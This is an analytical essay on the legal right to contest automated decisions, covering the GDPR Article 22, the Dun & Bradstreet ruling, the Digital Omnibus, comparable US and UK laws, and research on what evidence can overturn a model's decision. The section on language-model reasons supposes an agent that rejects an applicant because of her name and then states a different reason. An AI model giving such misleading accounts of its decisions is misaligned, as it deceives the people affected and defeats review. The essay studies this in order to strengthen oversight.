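A borrower who doesn't know why her rate went up can say little in a hearing. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and for years lawyers disagreed about how much that covered. The Court of Justice gave a fairly detailed answer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025.

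A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged CK insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. An Austrian court held that the agency had not explained the assessment properly. When CK tried to enforce that ruling, the City of Vienna refused, saying the agency had already done enough, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice.

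The Court ruled that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither would help an ordinary person understand what happened. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. It tied the duty to explain to Article 22, because people cannot properly express their view of a decision or contest it unless they understand the reasons for it.

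The borrower might learn, for example, that her rate would have stayed the same with a different postal code, which would give her something specific to dispute. Whether such answers can prove a decision wrong is a separate, more technical question.

The Court also limited the trade secrecy defense. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal its secrets has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law can't impose a blanket ban on disclosure to protect business secrets.

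AI agents may struggle to satisfy the phrase "actually applied". A credit agency can look up the weights in its formula. An agent built on a language model can write a fluent account of why it raised a rate, but that account is adequate only if it matches what produced the decision.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would have replaced the right in paragraph 1 with a list of conditions under which companies may make automated decisions. It would also have clarified that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The safeguards in paragraph 3 would have stayed.

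This has not become law. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on the package's data protection provisions. The European Parliament still had to adopt its own position before the two could negotiate, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. That article describes the Council's main GDPR changes but does not mention Article 22. The existing rules remain fully in force until the institutions agree on a text, as NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* points out.

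The member states moved away from parts of the Commission's plan during 2026. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a first compromise in March because it removed several of the changes the network considered most dangerous. EDRi still wanted the whole package rejected. By May, a draft from the Council of the EU again described Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The draft kept the Commission's idea that a company may automate a decision even if a human could also make it.

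That idea would make it much easier for an AI-run lender to rely on the contract exception. At present, a regulator can object that the lender doesn't need to automate its decisions about borrowers, because other lenders employ people to make them. If the final law removed this objection, borrowers would depend more heavily on the right to contest.

Another of the Council's proposals could affect the explanation. It would let companies treat a request for access to personal data as excessive if they can show "an abusive intention", according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The firm's example is someone who sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. The rule should not affect a borrower who asks once why her rate went up, but a lender might try to stretch it to cover people who keep asking because they got poor answers.

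### How other laws compare

Lawmakers elsewhere differ on how automated a decision must be to trigger a right and on what that right includes. The table shows the laws as of December 2026.

| Law | Trigger | Right | Reviewer | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention, a hearing, contesting the decision | A person acting for the controller | None for the review; one month to report on action taken, extendable by two | 25 May 2018 |
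| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Grounds to suspect a breach of the Act | Complaint to a public authority | Market surveillance authority | None | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, with significant adverse effects | Explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | None | None | 2 August 2026, but most high-risk rules follow on 2 December 2027 |
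| EU Platform Work Directive | Decision about a platform worker that an automated system makes or supports | Explanation, review, correction of decisions that infringe rights | The platform, which must provide a competent contact person | Two weeks to answer a request for review | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, a hearing, human intervention, contesting the decision | A person acting for the controller | None specific to the review | 5 February 2026 |
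| California's automated decision-making rules | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in a significant decision | Opt-out or, if the business prefers, an appeal; exceptions apply | For an appeal, a person with authority to overturn the decision | Generally 45 days, extendable to 90 | 1 January 2027 for existing uses |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Technology that materially influences a consequential decision with an adverse outcome | Correction of data, human review and reconsideration | A trained person whom the deployer designates | None for the review; notice within 30 days of the decision | 1 January 2027 |

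Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to an explanation but not to a review, so a borrower would still have to rely on the GDPR to get her rate changed. Article 86 also covers decisions that software only supports, which helps people whom Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover because an employee took a real part. It is unclear when Article 86 will start to apply in practice, because it depends on the AI Act's high-risk category. NautaDutilh explains that the rules for standalone high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment and credit scoring, don't apply until December 2027.

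Article 85 lets anyone who suspects a breach of the AI Act complain to the authority that supervises AI products. The complainant doesn't have to be the subject of a decision, and the authority can look at the whole system. But a complaint is closer to a tip-off than to an appeal, because the authority need only take it into account in its work.

Platform workers, such as couriers who get their jobs through an app, have the strongest rights of any group in the table. The Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, so a delivery platform run entirely by AI could not lawfully dismiss a courier. A worker who asks for a review must get a precise, reasoned answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation, and must also take the necessary steps to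 avoid such decisions in future, which may include changing the automated system or ceasing to use it. No other law in the table connects one person's complaint so directly to the rule behind the decision.

The UK has moved away from prohibiting significant decisions made by software alone. The 2025 Act lets companies make them on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, unless they use sensitive data. Safeguards resembling those in Article 22 now provide most of the protection. Much depends on what counts as meaningful human involvement, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A* shows that anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

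California leaves more of the choice to businesses. A business must either let people opt out of automated decisions or let them appeal to a human who has the authority to overturn the result. In hiring, it needs to offer neither if it uses the technology solely to assess whether an applicant can do the job, and if the technology works as intended and doesn't discriminate unlawfully.

The applicant whom Luna rejected in San Francisco probably could not use California's privacy law. It mainly covers businesses with annual revenue of more than about $26 million or with data on very large numbers of people, and one shop is unlikely to meet either threshold. Even if the law covered Andon Labs, the company might be able to use the hiring exception. The applicant would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination, and show much more than that Luna misjudged her.

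Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* has the most precise definition of a review. The reviewer must be trained for the task, have the authority to change the decision, consider the available and relevant primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output. The law covers technology that has a real effect on a decision even when a human makes that decision, so a company can't avoid the duty by having a manager give final approval.

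The same law weakens this right in several ways. A company must provide human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". People can correct false data about themselves, but not the predictions and scores a company derives from that data. A company may decide for itself to withhold a trade secret as long as it tells the person, whereas in the EU an authority or court would decide.

Enforcement is the biggest weakness. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these rights, and until 2030 the attorney general generally has to give a company 60 days to fix a violation if that seems possible. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. A borrower whose lender refuses her a review can ask the attorney general to act, but she can't sue under this law. In Pettit's terms, her control over the lender is conditional on an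 official's willingness to take up her complaint.

### Four types of right to contest

*The Right to Contest AI* (2021), by the American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, offers a scheme for comparing these laws. They argue that the United States should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, modeled on due process, in addition to regulating AI systems as a whole. They classify such rights along two axes. One runs from detailed rules to open standards, and the other from rights that emphasize procedure to rights that also establish what the person is entitled to in substance. Combining the ends of the axes gives four types, which existing laws can illustrate.

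American copyright law comes close to a purely procedural right to contest a decision. If a website removes a video after a copyright complaint, the person who posted it can send a counter-notice. The website doesn't need to work out who is right, but it has to restore the video after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant goes to court.

US law on credit card bills combines detailed deadlines with substantive rights. A customer has 60 days to dispute a charge, and the card company must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days. The law also defines what counts as a billing error, such as a charge for goods that never arrived, and bars the company from collecting the disputed amount until the dispute is resolved.

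Europe's right to be forgotten gives people a substantive right under an open standard. A person can demand that a search engine company remove links to information about them, such as outdated information. The company has to weigh the person's privacy against the public's interest, but the law contains little detail on how it should handle these requests.

Article 22 best fits the remaining type, a procedural right in the form of a standard. It guarantees a hearing without defining what makes a decision wrong or how the hearing should work. This flexibility is useful because a bank and a recruitment agency may need different procedures. But it also lets the organization under challenge design the hearing, and even a careful hearing could confirm a foolish decision. To win, the borrower will often need a substantive rule from elsewhere, such as a ban on discrimination or a term in her contract.

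The Platform Work Directive is closer to the credit card rules because it sets a two-week deadline and requires platforms to correct decisions that infringe workers' rights. Colorado's law is harder to classify, since its definition of the reviewer reads like a rule but commercial reasonableness is a very open standard.

### When there is nobody at the company to ask

Companies often argue that Article 22 doesn't apply to them because an employee took part in the decision. An AI-run lender could hardly make that argument if its agents raised a borrower's rate and no human looked at her file, since that decision is solely automated under any interpretation. The lender would then owe her human intervention, but it may have nobody who could provide it.

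The company can't give the job to another AI system, however accurate, because the article requires human intervention. It could turn to a human director, and some countries, including Britain, require every company to have at least one. A director has the authority to reverse the increase but may not know how the agents set rates, so may lack the competence that the 2018 guidelines require. A director who also owns the company would lose money by reversing the increase.

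The lender could instead pay an outside specialist to hear complaints, since nothing in Article 22 requires the reviewer to be an employee. The specialist would need access to the agents' records and the power to make decisions that the agents carry out. If the agents recalculate every rate each night, they might restore the increase the day after the specialist cancels it, unless someone has built the system to treat the specialist's decision as final.

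In the EU, an organization that makes important decisions about people under a contract or with their consent cannot be run entirely by AI. Its AI agents may set rates and answer letters, but a competent person must be able to reopen a case. A lender without such a person breaks the law even if all its decisions are good. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require organizations that use high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, whether or not anyone has complained.

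American law is less demanding. In Colorado, a lender with no staff could argue that its low rates depend on employing nobody and that human review is therefore not commercially reasonable. Accepting that argument would reward companies for removing the people who could have heard complaints. The attorney general must adopt rules on human review by 1 January 2027 and could use them to reject the argument, although National Law Review cautions that the final rules may come close to the date the law takes effect. In California, a lender without staff would struggle to offer either an appeal, which needs a human reviewer, or an opt-out, which needs another way to make the decision.

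If the EU lender does hire a reviewer, the borrower gets a person who can answer for the decision about her, which helps meet the tracing condition for meaningful human control. But the reviewer may have no say over the formula. A reviewer who upholds 40 complaints about the same postal code will probably realize that the code is a bad guide to who repays, but Article 22 doesn't require the lender to listen or let the reviewer change the formula. Platforms now have a duty to change or abandon a system that keeps infringing people's rights, and lawmakers could close the gap in Article 22 by extending that duty to lenders and other employers. They would need a broader duty to cover a formula that is merely unreasonable, because the platform duty applies only when a decision has broken the law.

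## What evidence can overturn a decision

A borrower who learns that a different postal code would have kept her rate down has something to argue about, but she hasn't yet shown that the lender made a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the standard methods of explaining a model can't show that a particular decision was wrong, though many researchers have assumed that a good explanation will expose a bad decision. They support their argument with formal definitions and proofs, and identify three other kinds of evidence that can show a decision was wrong.

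A person can challenge a decision with evidence that it departed from the organization's own standards. Most disputes never reach a court, so she usually has to persuade the organization that turned her down. If the organization still accepts those standards, such evidence gives it a reason to reverse the decision.

### What makes a decision wrong

Suppose someone asks the AI-run lender for a loan. The lender wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't observe in advance whether she will. It has to estimate the chance from features, which are things it can measure, such as her income and payment record. It also has to choose how much risk to accept. Say it approves only people who are more than 90% likely to repay, so that its threshold, τ (tau), is 0.9. With 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish three decisions:

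- The **normatively correct** decision is d∗ = y, where y is 1 if she would repay and 0 if she would not. A lender that could see the future would always make this decision.
- The **epistemically correct** decision is d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here x stands for her true features, and p(x) is the real probability that a person with those features repays.
- The **actual** decision is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise. The lender doesn't know p, so it relies on a model's estimate, p̂. It applies the model to the features in its files, x̃, which may contain mistakes.

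She can contest the decision on normative grounds if d̂(x̃) differs from d∗, and on epistemic grounds if d̂(x̃) differs from d(x). "Normative" here refers only to whether the decision fits the lender's aim and doesn't imply moral approval of that aim.

Suppose a loan applicant would repay, and 93% of people with her true features do. But the lender's file contains a court judgment against someone else with the same name, so the model puts her chance of repaying at 60% and the lender refuses her. Approval would be the correct decision based on either what she would do or her true features, so she can contest the refusal on either ground.

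Suppose the file is accurate, 85% of people with her features repay, and the model estimates exactly 85%. The refusal is epistemically correct, even though she would have repaid. Conversely, an applicant whose features warranted approval might have defaulted. Freiesleben and colleagues rank normative grounds as stronger than epistemic ones, but applicants can rarely prove them, because nobody can observe whether an applicant would have repaid a loan that the lender never made.

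### What an explanation can show

Explanations may expose a model's errors, but only when people combine them with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues, for example, trained a model on public data about 1,000 German borrowers. It refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved her for 1,382. People don't expect asking for more money to improve their chances, so something is evidently wrong with the model.

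It is less clear that her refusal was wrong. The model was right about 68% of the people in the test, but 70% of the borrowers were good risks, so a lender that approved everyone would have been right slightly more often. The model also refused about 26% of the good risks. The odd result about the loan amount is consistent with this poor record, but it doesn't show that the model misjudged her.

The same problem affects three popular methods of explanation, each of which can conflict with a different rule of thumb.

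| Method | What it finds | Rule of thumb it can conflict with | What a conflict proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | A very similar case that gets the opposite decision | Similar people should get the same decision | A wrong decision somewhere nearby |
| LIME | The direction in which each feature moves the model's estimate near her case | A better value on a feature should never lower the estimate | A wrong probability somewhere nearby |
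| Anchors | Conditions that almost always lead to the same decision near her case | Certain facts are reason enough for the opposite decision | A wrong decision somewhere nearby |

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes many small changes to a person's data, keeping each altered version within a chosen distance of the original. It records the model's output for each version and fits a simple linear formula to the results.

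The rules of thumb have exceptions. A lender may refuse a 17-year-old and approve an otherwise identical 18-year-old because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. Very high incomes sometimes come with irregular cash flow, which can make repayment less likely. Freiesleben and colleagues set such exceptions aside and assume that the person's intuition is right, but even then their proofs establish only that there is an error somewhere nearby. With counterfactuals, for example, if two people should get the same decision and the model treats them differently, it has made a mistake about one of them, but that may not be the person contesting the decision.

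One of their counterexamples, with one number changed, shows how this can happen. A lender uses one feature, a score x between 0 and 1, and approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 0.5. The true chance equals the score, p(x) = x, so the lender should approve people who score above 0.5. But its model estimates p̂(x) = 2x for scores below 0.5 and p̂(x) = 2 − 2x for scores of 0.5 and above. The estimate rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and then falls back to 0, so the lender approves people who score between 0.25 and 0.75 and refuses everyone else.

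A lender's model gives an applicant with a score of 0.2 an estimated repayment chance of 0.4, and the lender refuses her. According to her counterfactual explanation, a score of 0.26 would have produced an estimate of 0.52 and an approval. She correctly objects that such a small difference can't justify opposite decisions. However, the true chances of repayment at those scores are 0.2 and 0.26, both far below the threshold, so the lender should refuse applicants with either score. She has found a real error in the model, but correcting it would not overturn her refusal.

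LIME provides even weaker evidence against a decision. Near a score of 0.6, the same model's estimated probability falls as the score rises, when it should rise. Yet the model correctly approves every applicant who scores between 0.5 and 0.7, even though its probabilities there are wrong.

### Disagreement among equally good models

Developers base some choices in training a model on knowledge of the subject and some on convention. Others are arbitrary, such as the seed that sets the computer's random numbers. A different seed might have produced a model that is just as accurate overall but gives some people the opposite decision. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. They call the models that could have come from the same process, with the same data and standard of performance, a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

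Suppose the lender's developer trains 20 such models, and 7 approve the applicant while 13 refuse her. Only one decision is epistemically correct. If it is approval, 13 of the 20 models are wrong about her, or 65%. If it is refusal, 7 are wrong, or 35%. Without knowing which decision is correct, she can say that at least 35% of the models misjudge her. Freiesleben and colleagues state the general result as follows:

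P(d̂(x) ≠ d(x)) ≥ min{P(d̂(x) = 1), P(d̂(x) = 0)}

The estimate in this case is min(7/20, 13/20) = 0.35. The theorem assumes that the lender's model was drawn at random from the process that produced the others, and that the features on file are accurate. A lender could therefore reject the argument if it had good reason to think its model was better than the rest. Estimates from only a few models also tend to be somewhat too low.

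The 0.35 means that a lender that picks its model in this way has at least an estimated 35% chance of ending up with one that misjudges her. It isn't the probability that this refusal is wrong, because the theorem's probability is over the draw of the model. Her refusal may still be correct, in which case the seven models that would have approved her are wrong. The bound is the smaller of two shares, so it can't exceed 50% or show by itself that a refusal is more likely to be wrong than right. If all 20 models had refused her, the bound would be zero, but they might all have learned the same mistake from the same data.

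Freiesleben and colleagues count predictive multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that can warrant reversing a decision. A split of 7 to 13 seems too weak to warrant a reversal, unless the lender has a policy of deciding doubtful cases in the applicant's favor. But it is an excellent reason to reopen the case, so it would meet the lower standard that Huang and Grote set for triggering a review.

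The reviewer should also look at the estimates behind the split. If they cluster around the threshold, some at 0.89 and others at 0.91, her case is borderline under all the models. If some are at 0.5 and others at 0.99, the models classify her as different sorts of borrower, and more information about her could be very useful.

An organization could hide the disagreement by comparing its model only with models that give the same result. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the comparison models chosen at random from the plausible, high-performing ones, without looking at the applicant's data. They concede that this is demanding, because every model in the set would have to meet strict standards of fairness and accountability.

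### Wrong data and missing facts

The applicant has a simpler case if the lender's file is wrong. Her employment status may be out of date, her credit history may contain duplicate entries, or the lender may have attached a stranger's court record to her name. If she proves that her true features are x rather than the x̃ on file, and the model gives a different decision for x, the original decision was epistemically wrong.

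This conclusion assumes that the model makes epistemically correct decisions. A lender can hardly deny that without admitting that it relies on a model it doesn't trust. But the applicant has to show that correcting the error changes the result, since many errors make no difference. She therefore needs to see what the lender has on file and to run the model again with other inputs, which Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access.

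An applicant who uses this argument together with predictive multiplicity has to keep the two separate. When she points to wrong data in her file, she assumes the model is correct, but when she points to disagreement among models, she disputes the model and assumes the file is correct. She can argue them in the alternative, as lawyers often do, but she can't combine the two theorems into a single proof.

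Sometimes the file and the model are both sound, but the model's inputs leave out an important fact. A student flagged for cheating by a detector may have handwritten notes and a version history that show she wrote the essay herself. A loan applicant whose features give her an 85% chance of repaying may have just signed a contract for a better-paid job, which raises the chance to 95%. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence. Evidence E overrules a decision based on features X if taking E into account changes the correct decision, that is, if d_X(x) ≠ d_{X,E}(x, e).

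They defend the use of such evidence with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. They also claim, as a theorem, that if a lender knows the true probabilities, decisions that use both X and E will on average contain no more normative errors than decisions that use X alone. Their proof works for a threshold of 0.5, but the claim can fail at other thresholds.

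A hypothetical lender approves applicants who have at least a 90% chance of repaying. In one group, 92.5% would repay, so the lender approves everyone and is wrong about 7.5% of them. New evidence then shows that half the group is certain to repay and the other half has an 85% chance. The lender now refuses the second half, and because 85% of those people would have repaid, it is wrong about 42.5% of the whole group.

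The lender still has a reason to consider the evidence. A threshold of 0.9 makes sense if one bad loan costs as much as losing nine good customers. On that scale, considering the evidence reduces the lender's losses per 100 applicants from 67.5 to 42.5. So the principle holds for minimizing the lender's costs, but it doesn't guarantee that fewer people will be misjudged. In this example, the new evidence turned many approvals into refusals.

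Overruling evidence is also hard to use, because the lender has no model for estimating how much a job contract or a family's promise of help changes the odds. The applicant has to make that case herself, and the two sides usually negotiate. An AI-run lender might have an advantage here, because an agent built on a language model can read a contract or letter that a fixed scoring formula would have to ignore, though it may not weigh the document well. No evidence can correct some errors. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant with nothing in her favor who later wins the lottery and repays.

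Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people access to all this evidence. Its right to express a point of view would cover new facts, and its duty to explain could extend to what-if queries and figures on predictive multiplicity. Companies may object that this would be expensive and could expose proprietary models. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an organization can't help people contest its decisions, it may be questionable whether it should automate those decisions at all.

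### When a counterfactual is enough

Huang and Grote reach a similar view of counterfactual explanations by working through cases. In one, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. An explanation would reveal the mistake only if it happened to mention that ratio. The bank could more simply show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

In another case, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation given is that he is vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. Freiesleben and colleagues would presumably treat the thalassemia diagnosis as overruling evidence, and Huang and Grote show how the explanation helps him find that evidence. The explanation proves little on its own, but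 without knowing that his diet had driven the prediction, he might never have thought to mention the diagnosis.

The two papers differ most over discrimination. Huang and Grote hold that a single counterfactual such as "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" can be a sufficient basis for contesting a decision. The theorems don't contradict this. The applicant can object that the model used a characteristic it should not have used, without claiming that it misjudged her prospects, and the counterfactual is direct evidence for that objection. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can contest decisions on such ethical grounds, but leave these grounds aside because fairness researchers already discuss them widely.

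A Finnish case shows how strong such evidence can be. A system refused a man a loan, and when he asked for an explanation, he discovered that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. The Dutch data protection authority cites the case in draft guidance on explaining automated decisions, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026).

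Most people will not be so lucky with the explanation they get. Any decision has many true counterfactuals, and an organization that fears a complaint can choose a harmless one, for example that a PhD would have helped. Discrimination can also depend on a combination of characteristics. A model might still reject an applicant if only her race or only her gender were different, but accept her if both were. If there are ten characteristics a lender may not use, each with one alternative, someone would have to check 1,023 combinations to rule this out.

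Even the right counterfactual may need support from other evidence. Kyle Behm, an applicant with bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skill service jobs because of personality tests. To show discrimination, he had to establish that his condition had lowered his score and was not relevant to the work. Reports from his previous jobs helped with the second point, but another applicant with the same score might have had no such reports.

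Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put their own questions to the model, with a caseworker to help them decide what to ask. This closely resembles what-if access, although Freiesleben and colleagues want that access mainly for testing corrected data. The organization would have to limit the number of questions, because someone who asks enough of them may be able to copy the model or infer sensitive information.

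Both proposals depend on the organization's cooperation. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the two sides share a goal, since a lender profits from lending to someone who will repay. Huang and Grote treat a contest as adversarial. Either could be true of an AI-run lender, which might readily correct one applicant's file but resist running a comparison that could discredit the model it uses for everyone. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not settle who should supply the evidence or who should mediate when the two sides' interests diverge.

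### When a language model gives the reasons

The evidence so far concerns models that turn a fixed set of features into a number. An agent such as Luna can instead read an application and write its reasons for rejecting it, but those reasons may not be what produced the decision. The agent might mark down an applicant because of her name and then write that her work history was too irregular. She could spend her whole hearing proving that her work history was steady and never address the effect of her name.

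The Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines on the right to explanation on 21 April 2026, with comments open until 26 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). PPC Land reports that the draft treats a language model's explanation of itself as invalid, because the model can't evaluate its own parameters or training. In the draft's example, a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and explains that 3 times 3 is 9. This confirms the answer but doesn't show how the system arrived at it.

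The draft cites a 2024 academic paper for the broader claim that language models cannot explain themselves. The square root example illustrates this but doesn't prove it, and some of the reasons a model gives may well be accurate. The applicant still has a problem, because she can't tell whether a stated reason is accurate just by reading it.

The draft describes the usual alternatives, LIME and counterfactuals, as useful, but it cites a study that found no available technique complete enough to let a person check the decision. It finds no adequate technique for opaque models, which include large neural networks. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) states that organizations using such models are therefore unlikely to meet their duty to explain.

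If the final guidance keeps this position, Dutch companies will find it very hard to justify letting language-model agents make important decisions about people on their own, though courts could take a different view. The authority planned to publish the final version later in 2026, according to the notice for its CPDP workshop, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

An AI-run lender could avoid much of the difficulty by having its agents collect documents and answer questions while a small formula made the decision. The draft describes small regression models and decision trees as easy to explain. In its example, a model prices a house at €100,000 plus €5,000 per square meter, so anyone can see what an extra square meter adds. The agents could still make errors when turning documents into inputs for the formula, but the applicant could check those inputs.

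If the agent itself decides, experiments are better evidence than its own explanation. A reviewer could run the agent 20 times on the applicant's file and 20 times on a copy with a different name. If it approved her 7 times under her own name and 18 times under the other, the name almost certainly influenced the decision, whatever reason the agent gave. The 20 runs on the original file would also measure something like predictive multiplicity without anyone training new models. The bound applies here too, because its proof needs only a random draw and one correct answer. If the agent approves her in 7 of 20 runs, either the 7 approvals or the 13 denials are wrong, so it misjudges her in an estimated 35% of runs or more. These tests require records of the file, the instructions and the exact version of the model.

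An agent may also have no threshold to apply. Luna's founders told it to make a profit, and it rejected some applicants with very good resumes. If it never settled what it was trying to predict about them, or how sure it had to be, there is no epistemically correct decision to compare its rejections with. An AI-run organization has to commit to an aim and a threshold before anyone can use this kind of evidence against it.

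### The limits of the decision-maker's own standards

Once the organization has made that commitment, the evidence can show only that a decision fails to meet it. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that they address the beliefs behind a decision, not the norms. A student might argue that her school should not punish the use of generative AI in exams, or that its threshold for an accusation puts too many innocent students at risk. Both objections are serious, but neither shows that the school's decision was wrong under the definitions. The definitions also don't help if the data reflect past discrimination, because a prediction can fit such data and still be unjust.

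The applicant with an 85% chance of repaying is in the same position. Of every 100 people like her, 85 would repay, and the lender refuses them all. Her file is accurate, the model is sound and she has no new facts to offer, so she can prove only that the lender applied its threshold correctly. If the lender's agents raised the threshold from 90% to 95%, they would also refuse people with a 93% chance, and none of the three kinds of evidence would give those people grounds to object.

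## Building the possibility of challenge into the organization's systems

Much of the evidence that can overturn a decision disappears unless the organization saves it when making the decision. A borrower can't prove that her file contained a stranger's court record if the lender has since overwritten the file. Marco Almada made an early case for planning ahead in *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), which presents contestability by design as an answer to two problems with the legal right to human intervention. First, it is unclear whether the right covers only decisions that no human took part in or every decision that automated processing effectively shapes. Second, the right may not work in practice, because people may lack the information they need to use it and the human who intervenes may introduce new biases.

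Almada concludes that a way to contest decisions must be a requirement at every stage of a system's life. This makes the problem of scope less pressing, because an organization that lets people challenge every significant decision doesn't need to work out which ones the law counts as solely automated. It also helps with missing information, since designers can make the system save its inputs and reasons. It helps less with biased reviewers, though Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, credit Almada with the partial answer of comparing the results of decisions under human control with those of fully automated ones.

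### A contest as an exchange of arguments

Designers also need to know what a challenge requires. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, traces the word "contest" to the *litis contestatio* of Roman law, the stage at which the parties called witnesses and fixed the terms of the dispute. He infers that the right to contest in Article 22 of the GDPR requires a real exchange of arguments that ends in a judgment, so the organization must hear the person, let her bring evidence, and have someone impartial decide. An employee who checks that the software ran properly and confirms the result has intervened but has not responded to her arguments.

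Sarra shows that a weaker reading of Article 22 leads to a paradox. The article lists human intervention and contesting a decision separately, and its text does not clearly stop a company from using software to answer a challenge. That answer would be another automated decision, which the person affected could also contest, and software could answer that challenge too. The person can break the chain by asking for a human. But once a human has taken part, the company can claim that the decision is no longer solely automated and that the right to contest it has lapsed.

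Sarra's solution treats a decision that a human has changed as a new one, no longer based on automation alone, but a decision that a human has only confirmed still counts as automated, and the person affected can still contest it. This is one scholar's interpretation, not settled law, but it would stop an AI-run lender from avoiding challenges by paying a qualified person to confirm every refusal.

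He also argues that what counts as a sufficient explanation can't be settled in advance, because it depends on what the person disputes. The weights in a neural network describe how it reached a result, but the person may want to know why the lender considers that result acceptable. She can also question the lender's basic choices, including its use of an opaque system. A single challenge could therefore call the organization's direction into question, though this would achieve little unless the forum had the authority to consider it.

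### Five features and six practices

Alfrink and colleagues turned ideas like these into a design framework. They selected 19 papers published between 2016 and 2021 and sorted the papers' recommendations into five features of a system and six practices for developing one.

| Feature | Main users | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Developers | Limit what the system can do alone, for example by passing its decisions through a second system outside the organization and flagging disagreements |
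| Interactive control | Staff, sometimes the person affected | Lets them correct or override a decision, or add context to the data behind it |
| Explanations | The person affected | Tell her that the system has made a decision, how she can contest it, and why the organization considers it a good one |
| Human review and intervention requests | The person affected and her representatives | Give her a two-way exchange with someone who can change the decision |
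| Tools for scrutiny | The people affected and outsiders | Show how developers built the system, how well it performs and whom it may harm |

An AI-run organization would struggle most with interactive control, which relies mainly on staff to catch errors. A lender without staff could give some of that control to borrowers, for example by showing each applicant what its agents took from her documents and letting her correct it before they decide. Adding a second system to check decisions is easier, since software can do this cheaply and at any hour. But if both systems run on the same model, they will probably make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement will be weak evidence that a decision is correct.

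The practices start before anyone writes code, with ex-ante safeguards, in which developers assess possible harms and settle what people may contest. During design they take an agonistic approach, in which the people affected, or representatives chosen much as jurors are, argue with developers about how the system should represent them. They aim to agree on a procedure for handling disagreements, which may continue. Quality assurance includes bias tests and rounds of feedback during development, and monitoring for unfair results after deployment. Throughout, risk mitigation means teaching users what the system does well and badly, and third-party oversight gives regulators and civil society groups a role, including as trusted recipients of trade secrets.

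Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that many of their source papers did not test their proposals in practice, and that their own framework still needs validation. The framework is a good summary of what researchers think contestability requires, but it does not show that an organization with all eleven elements would correct more of its mistakes than one with three.

### Recommendations for government systems

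*Challenging the Machine*, by the American specialists Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), reaches similar conclusions about government. Its 17 recommendations followed a January 2024 workshop with officials, technology companies, academics and advocates. It recommends that agencies notify both the public before adopting an automated system and each person whose case the system helps decide. It also recommends that agencies test the means of contesting on real cases before launch, without leaving anyone in the trial worse off than under the old system, and that contractors not be allowed to use trade secrecy to block a challenge.

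The recommendations also cover systems that only advise a human, such as one that produces a credit score a loan officer has to follow. Almada set out two readings of the right to intervention, and this is the wider one.

Another recommendation is that software must not narrow the legal standard it applies. If the law grants a treatment on grounds of "medical necessity", a patient must be able to prove necessity on appeal using factors that the program does not consider.

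Landau and colleagues also want every system to have an off-ramp, meaning that the agency can stop using automation if people turn out to be unable to contest the automated decisions. A welfare office can return to caseworkers, at some cost, but an AI-run lender has no human process to return to. It would have to arrange one in advance, perhaps by contracting with another lender to take over its loans.

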